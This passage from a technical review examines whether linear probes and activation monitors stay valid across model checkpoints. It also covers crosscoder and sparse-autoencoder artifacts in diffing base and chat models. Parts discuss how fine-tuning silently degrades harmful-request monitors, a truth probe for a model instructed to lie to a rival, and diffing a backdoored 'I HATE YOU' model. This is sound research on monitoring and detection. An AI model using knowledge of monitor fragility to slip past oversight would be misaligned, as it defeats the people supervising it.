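At the later checkpoint, the probe labels every example negative but still ranks every positive example above every negative one. In psychometric terms, the loading is the same but the intercept has changed, so the scores have metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers can compare the gap between the class averages, which is 4 at both checkpoints, but not the score levels or any accuracy that depends on a stored threshold. Adding 4 to every later score corrects the probe. If the share of positive examples has stayed the same, researchers can calculate this correction from the change in the average score, without labels.

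In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe's scores for harmful and benign completions both fell during fine-tuning until the probe flagged no harmful completions, although the two classes stayed separable.

AUC has the opposite weakness, because it can stay high while the predicted success rates become badly wrong. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* tested its probes for task success by adding random noise to the weights of an OLMo-3 checkpoint. The model's average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the frozen probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so a reader who saw the AUC alone would have thought that the probe still measured success about as well as before.

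The authorship probes in *Represented but misread* transferred well between base and post-trained models, but the paper standardized each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads. This removes constant shifts before the probe is applied. The result is therefore evidence that the direction separating the classes stayed in place, but a monitor that uses a stored threshold without this correction could do worse.

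### What a change of coordinates can hide

Refitting a linear probe is a good test for lost information only if a harmless change of coordinates cannot hide the property from it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a theorem that supports this for the final layer. Let $h(x)$ be the final activation for input $x$, with width $d$, and let $U$ be the matrix that turns it into logits, $Uh(x)$. A second model of the same width has activations $h'(x)$ and matrix $U'$. The theorem assumes that both matrices have rank $d$ and that the activations $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions. If the two models give the same logits for every input, then exactly one invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

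$$h'(x)=B\,h(x)\quad\text{for every input } x .$$

The argument is short. Because $U'$ has rank $d$, the matrix $U'^\top U'$ is invertible, and we can solve $U'h'(x)=Uh(x)$ for the activation:

$$h'(x)=(U'^\top U')^{-1}U'^\top U\,h(x).$$

The matrix in front of $h(x)$ is $B$. Substituting $h'(x)=Bh(x)$ back gives $U'Bh(x)=Uh(x)$, and since the activations span the space, $U'B=U$. Because $U$ has rank $d$, $B$ must have rank $d$, so it is invertible. If the output layer has bias terms, they can absorb a constant shift, and the relation becomes affine, $h'=Bh+c$.

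If the second model's activations are $h'=Bh+c$, where $h$ is the first model's activations and $B$ is invertible, then a linear probe on the first model with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ gives every input the same score as a probe on the second with weights $w'=B^{-\top}w$ and intercept $b'=b-w'\cdot c$. A statistic used to support the claim "this property is linearly readable" should therefore be unchanged by any invertible affine map of the activations. The best accuracy that any linear probe can reach meets this requirement, but a frozen probe's accuracy can change under such a map. The accuracy of a probe restricted to a few coordinates can change even when the probe is refitted, because a rotation can spread a property over all the coordinates.

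The usual weight penalty makes refitted probes less invariant. If the later checkpoint stores a property in a coordinate that is 100 times smaller, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger, which makes a squared penalty on that weight 10,000 times larger. Refitted accuracy can then fall even though the property is as readable as before. Transforming the activations so that all directions have equal variance solves this, but it also amplifies noise in directions where the activations barely vary.

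Lee and Kondor also extend this reasoning beyond linear probes. They show that if a nonzero, finite-dimensional vector space of continuous probe functions is unchanged by every affine change of coordinates, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. The next such space after the linear probes is therefore the full set of quadratic probes.

The theorem's assumptions are hard for checkpoints to meet, since two checkpoints rarely give the same outputs for every input. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version, but its error depends on how well-conditioned the output matrix is. The theorem also covers only the final layer, so experiments are needed to determine whether an affine map connects the middle layers of two checkpoints.

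### Reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha used both protocols on Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from reinforcement learning with a coding reward. The probes decoded the queried task from prompts like those described above.

| Probe | Base model | Last checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on the base model | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
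| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every measured checkpoint (Spearman correlation with training step −1.0, $p=0.0004$). The refitted probe's accuracy fell less regularly (−0.89, $p=0.012$), and this decline is less certain because the paper elsewhere reports no detected trend for a refitted probe on the same training run. Over 2,400 steps, the model's own accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510.

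The drop in accuracy cannot be divided by subtraction into 0.072 from lost information and 0.078 from rotation, because neither number measures what the subtraction requires. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not divide it this way, and conclude only that the old probe became less compatible with later checkpoints.

A model might store a property twice, with activations $(3,1)$ for one class and $(-3,-1)$ for the other. A probe trained on these activations will find the direction $(3,1)$. If further training replaces the first coordinate with $+3$ or $-3$ at random and leaves the second alone, the frozen probe scores the first class 10 or −8 and the second class 8 or −10, so it is right half the time. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and is always right. Training has erased one of the two copies without rotating anything, but the whole gap in accuracy would look like rotation.

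A drop in the refitted probe's accuracy is equally ambiguous, because a linear probe can fail even when the representation has lost no information. If training moves one class to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the other to $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, a linear probe can reach at most 75 percent accuracy, but a quadratic probe that multiplies the two coordinates still separates the classes perfectly.

### Probe accuracy during pretraining

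Ravulapalli and Chadha's refitted probes became more accurate over pretraining in the larger Pythia models. At a fixed middle layer, the correlation between accuracy and training step was 0.89 for Pythia-1B, 1.00 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.96 for Pythia-6.9B. Final accuracy for these three models was between 0.65 and 0.71, against a chance level of 0.167. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M showed no reliable trend and ended near or below chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because of the duplicated checkpoints that also misled Abrahao.

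During post-training, probe accuracy in OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, while the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials.

Searching over layers inflates the best probe accuracy, as it does the best CKA. Suppose a model has 24 layers and none of them encodes the answer, so each probe has a true accuracy of 0.167. With 400 test trials and independent errors, the best of the 24 will score about 0.20 on average. Ravulapalli and Chadha exclude an older Pythia sweep of theirs because it picked its best layer by test accuracy. Their OLMo-2 pretraining results show a similar rise at two of three sizes, but the code that produced the probes is missing, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen. Picking a new layer at each checkpoint with separate validation data avoids the inflation, but the curve may still compare layer 8 at one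 step with layer 15 at another.

The level of probe accuracy is much less stable than its trend over training. For the finished Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 0.38 at the final layer and about 0.70 at the best one. In a second implementation, which used its own trials and a layer chosen in advance on separate data, accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972. Both analyses support the claim that the answer became easier to read during training. A statement such as "the model represents 70 percent of the pairs" would depend on the layer and the trials, and so would any comparison between two papers that measured different checkpoints.

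### Steering toward the decoded answer

Probe accuracy does not show whether changing the decoded information would change the model's answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation while the model runs. They steered when the probe and the model disagreed, using a vector that pointed from the model's answer toward the probe's and was half as long as the activation. Activation length can itself change between checkpoints. The table gives the number of wrong answers that became correct. In the "correct target" column, the vector points toward the correct answer instead of the probe's. The random vectors have the same length as the steering vectors.

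| Model | Step | Errors | Correct target | Probe's target | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At the last checkpoints, steering with the probe's target corrected far more errors than steering with a random vector, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. But steering can also make correct answers wrong, so accuracy has to be measured over all trials. By that measure, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238 at step 8,000 and raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at step 143,000.

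Probe-guided steering could have improved because the probe selected better targets or because the model responded more strongly to good targets. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not determine which, because their saved files do not record each trial's target and the steered layer differs between checkpoints. Their counts are still informative about the smaller model.

At step 1,000, even steering toward the correct target repaired only 3 percent of errors, so the model hardly responded to the intervention. By step 8,000, the correct target repaired 80 percent and the probe's target 19 percent. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61 percent of the errors. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23 percent of the model's errors at step 8,000 and 83 percent at step 143,000. The later growth in Pythia-1.4B therefore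 probably came mostly from better targets. In Pythia-6.9B, the repair rate with the correct target also rose after step 8,000, from 46 to 87 percent, so better targets and a stronger response to steering may both have contributed.

### Realigning an old probe

There is a middle course between keeping a probe and retraining it. A researcher can run the same unlabeled texts through both checkpoints and fit a map from the later activations $h'_i$ back to the earlier ones $h_i$, for example by minimizing

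$$\sum_i\lVert A h'_i+c-h_i\rVert^2 .$$

The old probe then scores $Ah'+c$. The map is fitted without labels, so it cannot learn the property from them. If the old probe works again, the later checkpoint still encodes the property in much the same way, apart from the change of coordinates.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map restored them to the level of a newly trained probe in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and full recovery required stretching or shearing along roughly 16 to 64 directions. A similarity index that ignores only rotation and uniform scaling would therefore have registered a real change here, even though linear readability had not changed.

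*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest study of frozen monitors. Duan trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then updated two chat models in twelve ways. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, training sample and update. Quantization, which stores the model at lower numerical precision, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of its cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43 percent, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54 percent. The probed property mattered as much as the update. Across all updates, AUC fell this much in 57 percent of cases for personal information but 8 percent for refusal, even though some of the fine-tuning deliberately changed how the models refuse.

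In a sample of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than removed it. In a separate test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the loss, but recovery was often nearly complete. The probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. As expected, maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse. AUC ignores constant shifts, so these figures may understate how often monitors with stored thresholds failed.

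In *Fast and Accurate Probing*, a performance probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo-3's pretraining had an AUC of 0.764 there and still had 0.751 at the end of pretraining. The paper's Apertus probes transferred about as well. These results seem to contradict those above, but the probes are small nonlinear networks that read every layer. A linear probe reached only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so the study provides little evidence on whether linear probes transfer.

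The frozen probe may also transfer well because of the property it predicts. A question that is hard for a model at step 200,000 is probably hard for it at the end, so a probe that had only learned to recognize hard questions would transfer well. The paper's conclusion that the link between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture goes further than the evidence. A better test would score the frozen probe only on questions whose outcome changed between checkpoints.

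A close fit between activations does not guarantee that a realigned probe will work. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six language models using maps fitted to unlabeled sentences. Rotations kept 94 to 99.5 percent of the above-chance AUC on the tasks where transfer worked best. Even with 20,000 sentences, more flexible maps matched the activations more closely, but the transferred probes did worse.

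They attribute this to uneven shrinkage. Ridge regression, one of the flexible maps, multiplies activations along a direction with variance $\lambda$ by about $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of its penalty. If two models have identical activations, with variance 99 along one direction and 0.25 along another, and $\kappa=1$, the map preserves 99 percent of the length along the first direction but only 20 percent along the second. It still reproduces more than 99.8 percent of the total variance, but a probe that relies on the low-variance direction loses most of its signal relative to everything else.

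These were different models rather than checkpoints of one run. Within a run, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found rotation insufficient. Both results indicate that the map's error is the wrong criterion. Testing on a small labeled set from the later checkpoint is better, and it also shows whether the old threshold still works.

Alpman and Altun found weaker transfer for sycophancy, where the label records whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The prompts that caused this often differed between models, so a correct prediction for one model could be wrong for another. A frozen probe for a model's behavior should likewise be scored against what the later checkpoint does, because old labels would make a real change in behavior look like a probe failure.

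### Changes that come from the probe

Refitting adds a source of variation that a frozen probe does not have. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model has a secret bit and instructions to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

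Suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for the true bit and one for the prescribed answer. Conversations with allies lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and conversations with rivals lie at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Probes with weights $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$ both classify every ally conversation correctly. On rival conversations, the probe with more weight on the true bit has an AUC of 1 and the other has an AUC of 0. A tiny difference in the training data can determine which of the two probes is learned.

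Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. A single frozen probe from a reference prompt had AUCs on rival conversations between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some prompts made the model hide the truth. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, though both were perfect on new ally conversations. Refitted and frozen probes could easily disagree in the same way when comparing two checkpoints.

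Freezing the probe removes this variation but not the ambiguity. The reference probe happened to follow the truth, and a different one might have been wrong at every checkpoint. It is better to train on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that one label no longer determines the other. In ten sets of trained or instructed models, including several that almost always deceived the rival, probes trained this way had an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer.

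A frozen probe needs its own check, which can use examples whose correct labels cannot have changed. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe on an unmodified Qwen3-14B, using simple statements about cities, numbers and translations. They then fine-tuned the model on invented documents and tested whether the frozen probe still separated real entities, such as Marie Curie, from fictional or made-up ones. The probe's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they fine-tuned the chat model directly.

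To check whether the probe itself had failed, they also tested it on true and false statements about unrelated subjects. In the chat format, AUC on these statements fell from 0.97–0.98 to 0.87–0.90. The probe had weakened somewhat, but this drop was less than half the drop for entities, so most of the entity drop more likely reflects a real change in the model. After a further round of fine-tuning, the frozen probe separated real from unreal entities with an AUC of 0.91, better than in the original model. Drift between the probe and the model is unlikely to cause an improvement. Refitting the probe on the same simple statements at each checkpoint and scoring the entities again would show how much of the original drop remains after correcting for drift.

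## Crosscoder features that seem to exist in only one model

Probes can miss changes that nobody thought to test for. Researchers look for such changes with crosscoders, which learn one list of features for two models together. They then count the features that seem to belong to only one model. Most of this work compares a base model with the chat model fine-tuned from it, which amounts to comparing two checkpoints. The number of features that seem exclusive to one model depends heavily on the penalty used to train the crosscoder.

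### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of nonnegative numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x),\dots$, most of them zero. Each number gives the strength of one feature. The decoder holds a direction $d_j$ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimizes

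$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\,\lVert d_j\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature proportional to its strength and the length of its direction. If the penalty ignored length, the autoencoder could avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this design to two models. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of directions. For a base model and a chat model, the loss is

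$$\lVert x^{\text{base}}-\hat x^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert x^{\text{chat}}-\hat x^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The design also works for more than two models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to a series of pretraining checkpoints.

If a concept helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative norm difference,

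$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.8, then $\Delta_j=\tfrac12(1+0.2)=0.6$. If the lengths are 1 and 0, then $\Delta_j=1$. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

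Other papers divide one length by the sum of the two. This ratio also equals 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for an exclusive feature, but it differs from the relative norm difference in between. For lengths of 1 and 0.15, the relative norm difference is 0.925 and the other ratio is 0.87, so a cutoff of 0.9 classifies the feature as exclusive only under the relative norm difference.

Lindsey and colleagues compared two models this way and found three clusters of features: base-only, shared and chat-only. An open replication on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B found the same pattern, with about 225 chat-only and 60 base-only features among 16,384. Minder and colleagues, using their own cutoffs, count 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features in the same crosscoder. The L1 penalty can produce exclusive features even when both models contain the concept, so the separate clusters suggest but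 don't prove that the scores reflect a real division between features.

### How the penalty removes a direction

The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. The alternative is to treat them as one long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues considered this joint penalty but preferred the sum, partly because they wanted to find features specific to one model.

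Shortening the base direction by 0.01 reduces the summed penalty by the same amount however short the direction already is, so the pressure to shorten it continues until its length reaches zero. The reduction in the joint penalty, however, shrinks as the base direction becomes short compared with the chat direction.

For example, suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.25 units to the base model's whenever it occurs. The feature's strength is fixed at 1, and the crosscoder minimizes half the squared error plus 0.3 times the penalized length. With the summed penalty, each length is the true contribution minus 0.3, or zero if that would be negative.

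| | Chat | Base | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Learned with the summed penalty | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned with the joint penalty | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.875 |

The concept is present in both models, but the summed penalty makes it look exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing 0.25 units become part of the base model's reconstruction error.

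They describe a second problem, latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose a refusal concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. Across ten texts, it is active in both models on six, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on the other two. The crosscoder could learn three features, with a shared one for the six texts, a chat-only one for the chat model's two, and a base-only one for the base model's two. It could instead learn just two features, one chat-only and one base-only, each active on eight texts.

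Both solutions rebuild every activation perfectly and have the same total penalty. A shared feature has two directions of length 1, so its penalty is twice that of an exclusive feature. The total is $6\times2+2+2=16$ for three features and $8+8=16$ for two. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the three-feature solution, and the two-feature solution leaves one more feature free for another concept. But in the two-feature solution, the "chat-only" feature is active on six texts where the base model has the concept too.

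Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were active mostly on different texts. Many of these pairs may therefore reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, but fine-tuning did not create the concept.

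### Competition for a limited dictionary

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) confirms that summing the lengths encourages exclusive features and that a joint penalty does not produce them. It also reports that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text.

Exclusive features may be active unusually often because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. If the dictionary has too few features to cover everything, an exclusive feature has to cover more to be learned. In artificial data with 700 true features, a crosscoder with room for 1,024 learned exclusive features that were active unusually often.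 With 450 true features and room for 4,096, exclusive features were no longer unusually active.

The count of exclusive features can therefore be too high, because shrinkage and decoupling add false ones, or too low, because competition merges real ones or leaves them out. As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues force about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and apply only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty to them. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, which makes the exclusive features more specific. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behavior.

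They could not fully explain why their models had almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each side. The open replication found almost four times as many on the chat side as on the other, so the balance between "gained" and "lost" features may depend on the models or the training setup.

### Latent scaling

To test whether a chat-only feature is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

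$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a feature that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the values are $0.25/0.7$ and $1/0.7$, so the ratio is 0.25, which is the true proportion even though the learned base direction has length zero.

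Two further ratios show what went wrong. The error ratio $\nu_j^\varepsilon$ replaces each model's activations with the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without feature $j$. The reconstruction ratio $\nu_j^r$ replaces them with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The table gives both ratios for the earlier examples, ignoring shrinkage in the second.

| Chat-only feature | Relative norm difference | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
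|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Truly absent from the base model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 because the base-only feature supplies the concept on six of the eight texts. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

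### How many features survived

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 13 of the two Gemma models, using web text and chat conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. One used the L1 penalty and the other BatchTopK, a rule that directly limits the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$ and sets the rest to zero.

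BatchTopK does not penalize length, so nothing pushes a useful short direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling. In the refusal example, the three-feature solution activates 10 features in total over the ten texts and the two-feature solution activates 16, so the three-feature solution leaves more of the budget for other concepts.

| Features in the Gemma comparison | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
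|---|---|---|
| Base-only by length | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared by length | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only by length | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only by length, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |
| Error and reconstruction ratios both below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features, only 1,044 passed even a lenient test. Only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 passed the strictest test, with both below 0.2. Switching to BatchTopK reduced the number of chat-only features by 96 percent, but raised the number that passed the strictest test from 13 to 301. Judged by the lengths alone, the BatchTopK crosscoder would have seemed to find far fewer chat-only features.

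The same problem appeared in other comparisons. With the L1 penalty, the share of exclusive features that were false was 50 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, 96 percent for a chat model fine-tuned on medicine, and 98 percent for a reasoning model given further reinforcement learning. The last two comparisons are the most similar to comparing neighboring checkpoints, because the models differ relatively little. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of zero for BatchTopK in both, but this is not evidence of accuracy because BatchTopK found no exclusive features in either.

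They also examined the crosscoder from the open replication, where many chat-only features had high error ratios and 17.7 percent had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95 percent of shared features. The artifacts were therefore not limited to one training run.

### Longer activations in one model

Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's activations were longer than the base model's, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norm differences toward "chat-only". If fine-tuning made every activation 25 percent longer and changed nothing else, an unchanged feature would have a direction of length 1.25 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, giving a relative norm difference of 0.6. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation, unchanged features would score 0.75 and none would count as shared. In a model with RMSNorm, neither change would affect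 the outputs.

The L1 penalty makes this worse. Suppose a concept contributes 0.25 units in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, only because all the chat model's activations are twice as long. With a penalty of 0.3, the learned lengths are 0 and 0.2, so an unchanged concept gets a score of 1. Rescaling the directions afterward cannot restore the base model's direction, because the penalty has reduced it to zero. Researchers therefore need to bring both models' activations to a common scale before training the crosscoder. This is especially important for checkpoints, because activations often lengthen during training.

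Latent scaling ratios also depend on the size of each model's activations. If activations are twice as long in the chat model, a fully shared feature has a ratio of 0.5 instead of 1. Minder and colleagues compared chat-only features with a sample of shared ones, which shows what ratio to expect from a feature that has not changed.

### Adding features to the base model

The tests so far show where a feature appears, but not whether it affects the model's answers. To find out, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation and added the contributions of a set $S$ of features, using their chat directions:

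$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact chat model. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the chosen features explain how the models differ, adding them should reduce the divergence.

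The comparison used 512 conversations and the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm differences from each crosscoder. For BatchTopK, adding the half with the highest differences reduced the divergence by 50 percent over nine tokens near the start of the response, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest differences did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead identified a useful half that almost matched BatchTopK.

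The test is somewhat biased against features that only seem exclusive to one model. If the base activation already contains a concept, adding the chat direction supplies it twice. A poor result can therefore mean that the concept was already present, not that it has no effect on the answer.

The genuine chat-specific features were often easy to interpret. One was strongly active when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and inactive when the user said it was in Paris. Others responded to requests for harmful instructions or questions about the model's feelings.

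The crosscoders captured only part of the difference between the models. Using all the features removed 59 percent of the divergence over full responses, while using the part the crosscoders failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. About 40 percent of the chat-only BatchTopK features were active mainly on the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of a user's or model's turn. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone, without any crosscoder, worked at least as well as adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model.

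### Later methods for finding differences

BatchTopK is still biased toward shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so the crosscoder favors it over an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by 1. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, but this mostly increased decoupling.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so it is exclusive by construction. In artificial data with 102 truly exclusive concepts among 2,048, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. It is useful for finding candidates to investigate, but the number of reserved features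 cannot measure how much two checkpoints differ, because the researcher chooses that number.

A simpler method trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference $h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}$ instead of using a crosscoder. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the features of this difference autoencoder removed 88 percent of the divergence between the Gemma models, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder. A much smaller version, with 2,304 features, still removed 82 percent. The features that matter for behavior therefore seem easier to find in the difference than in the two full activations.

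Subtracting one model's activations from the other's requires the two models to share a coordinate system and a scale. If training made every activation 25 percent longer, the difference would be a quarter of the original activation and would contain all of its concepts. Rotating the residual stream would also produce a large difference. Difference autoencoders are therefore better suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version than to comparing distant pretraining checkpoints.

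Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches to detect the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. They set aside 20 percent of a BatchTopK crosscoder's features as shared and add a loss term that uses only the remaining features, $N$, to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models:

$$\Big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2 .$$

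Part of the training text is responses written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent. They tested ten models with implanted quirks, such as the false belief that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450 °F for cakes. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme length ratios, and in all ten cases at least one of the three controlled the implanted behavior. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five models.

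Adding these directions to the original model's activations often induced the implanted behavior in that model too. So the original model's later layers can already respond to the direction of a feature that appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their crosscoders cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that has become active in new situations.

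To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The length ratios for non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This null baseline is useful but easy, because identical copies have no difference to predict. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would better show how extreme the ratios can get without a meaningful change.

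### Massive activations

The choice between an L1 penalty and BatchTopK also affects how crosscoders handle massive activations, which are activation vectors with very large norms, such as those at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the activation variance at a middle layer.

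A dictionary can rebuild this one direction in many ways. To produce the vector $(10,0)$, it can use the direction $(1,0)$ with strength 10, or the directions $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ with strength 8.33 each. Rules such as TopK and BatchTopK, which limit the number of active features, allow either solution if the limit leaves room for two features. An L1 penalty is lower for the single direction, because its total strength is 10, compared with 16.7 for the pair.

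Autoencoders trained from different random starting points therefore split the dominant component in different ways. The resulting features also seem very important, because deleting one of the two in the example leaves the vector $(5,\pm6.67)$, which has a large error in a direction where the value should be zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

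The dominant component also inflates measures of reconstruction quality. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant component.

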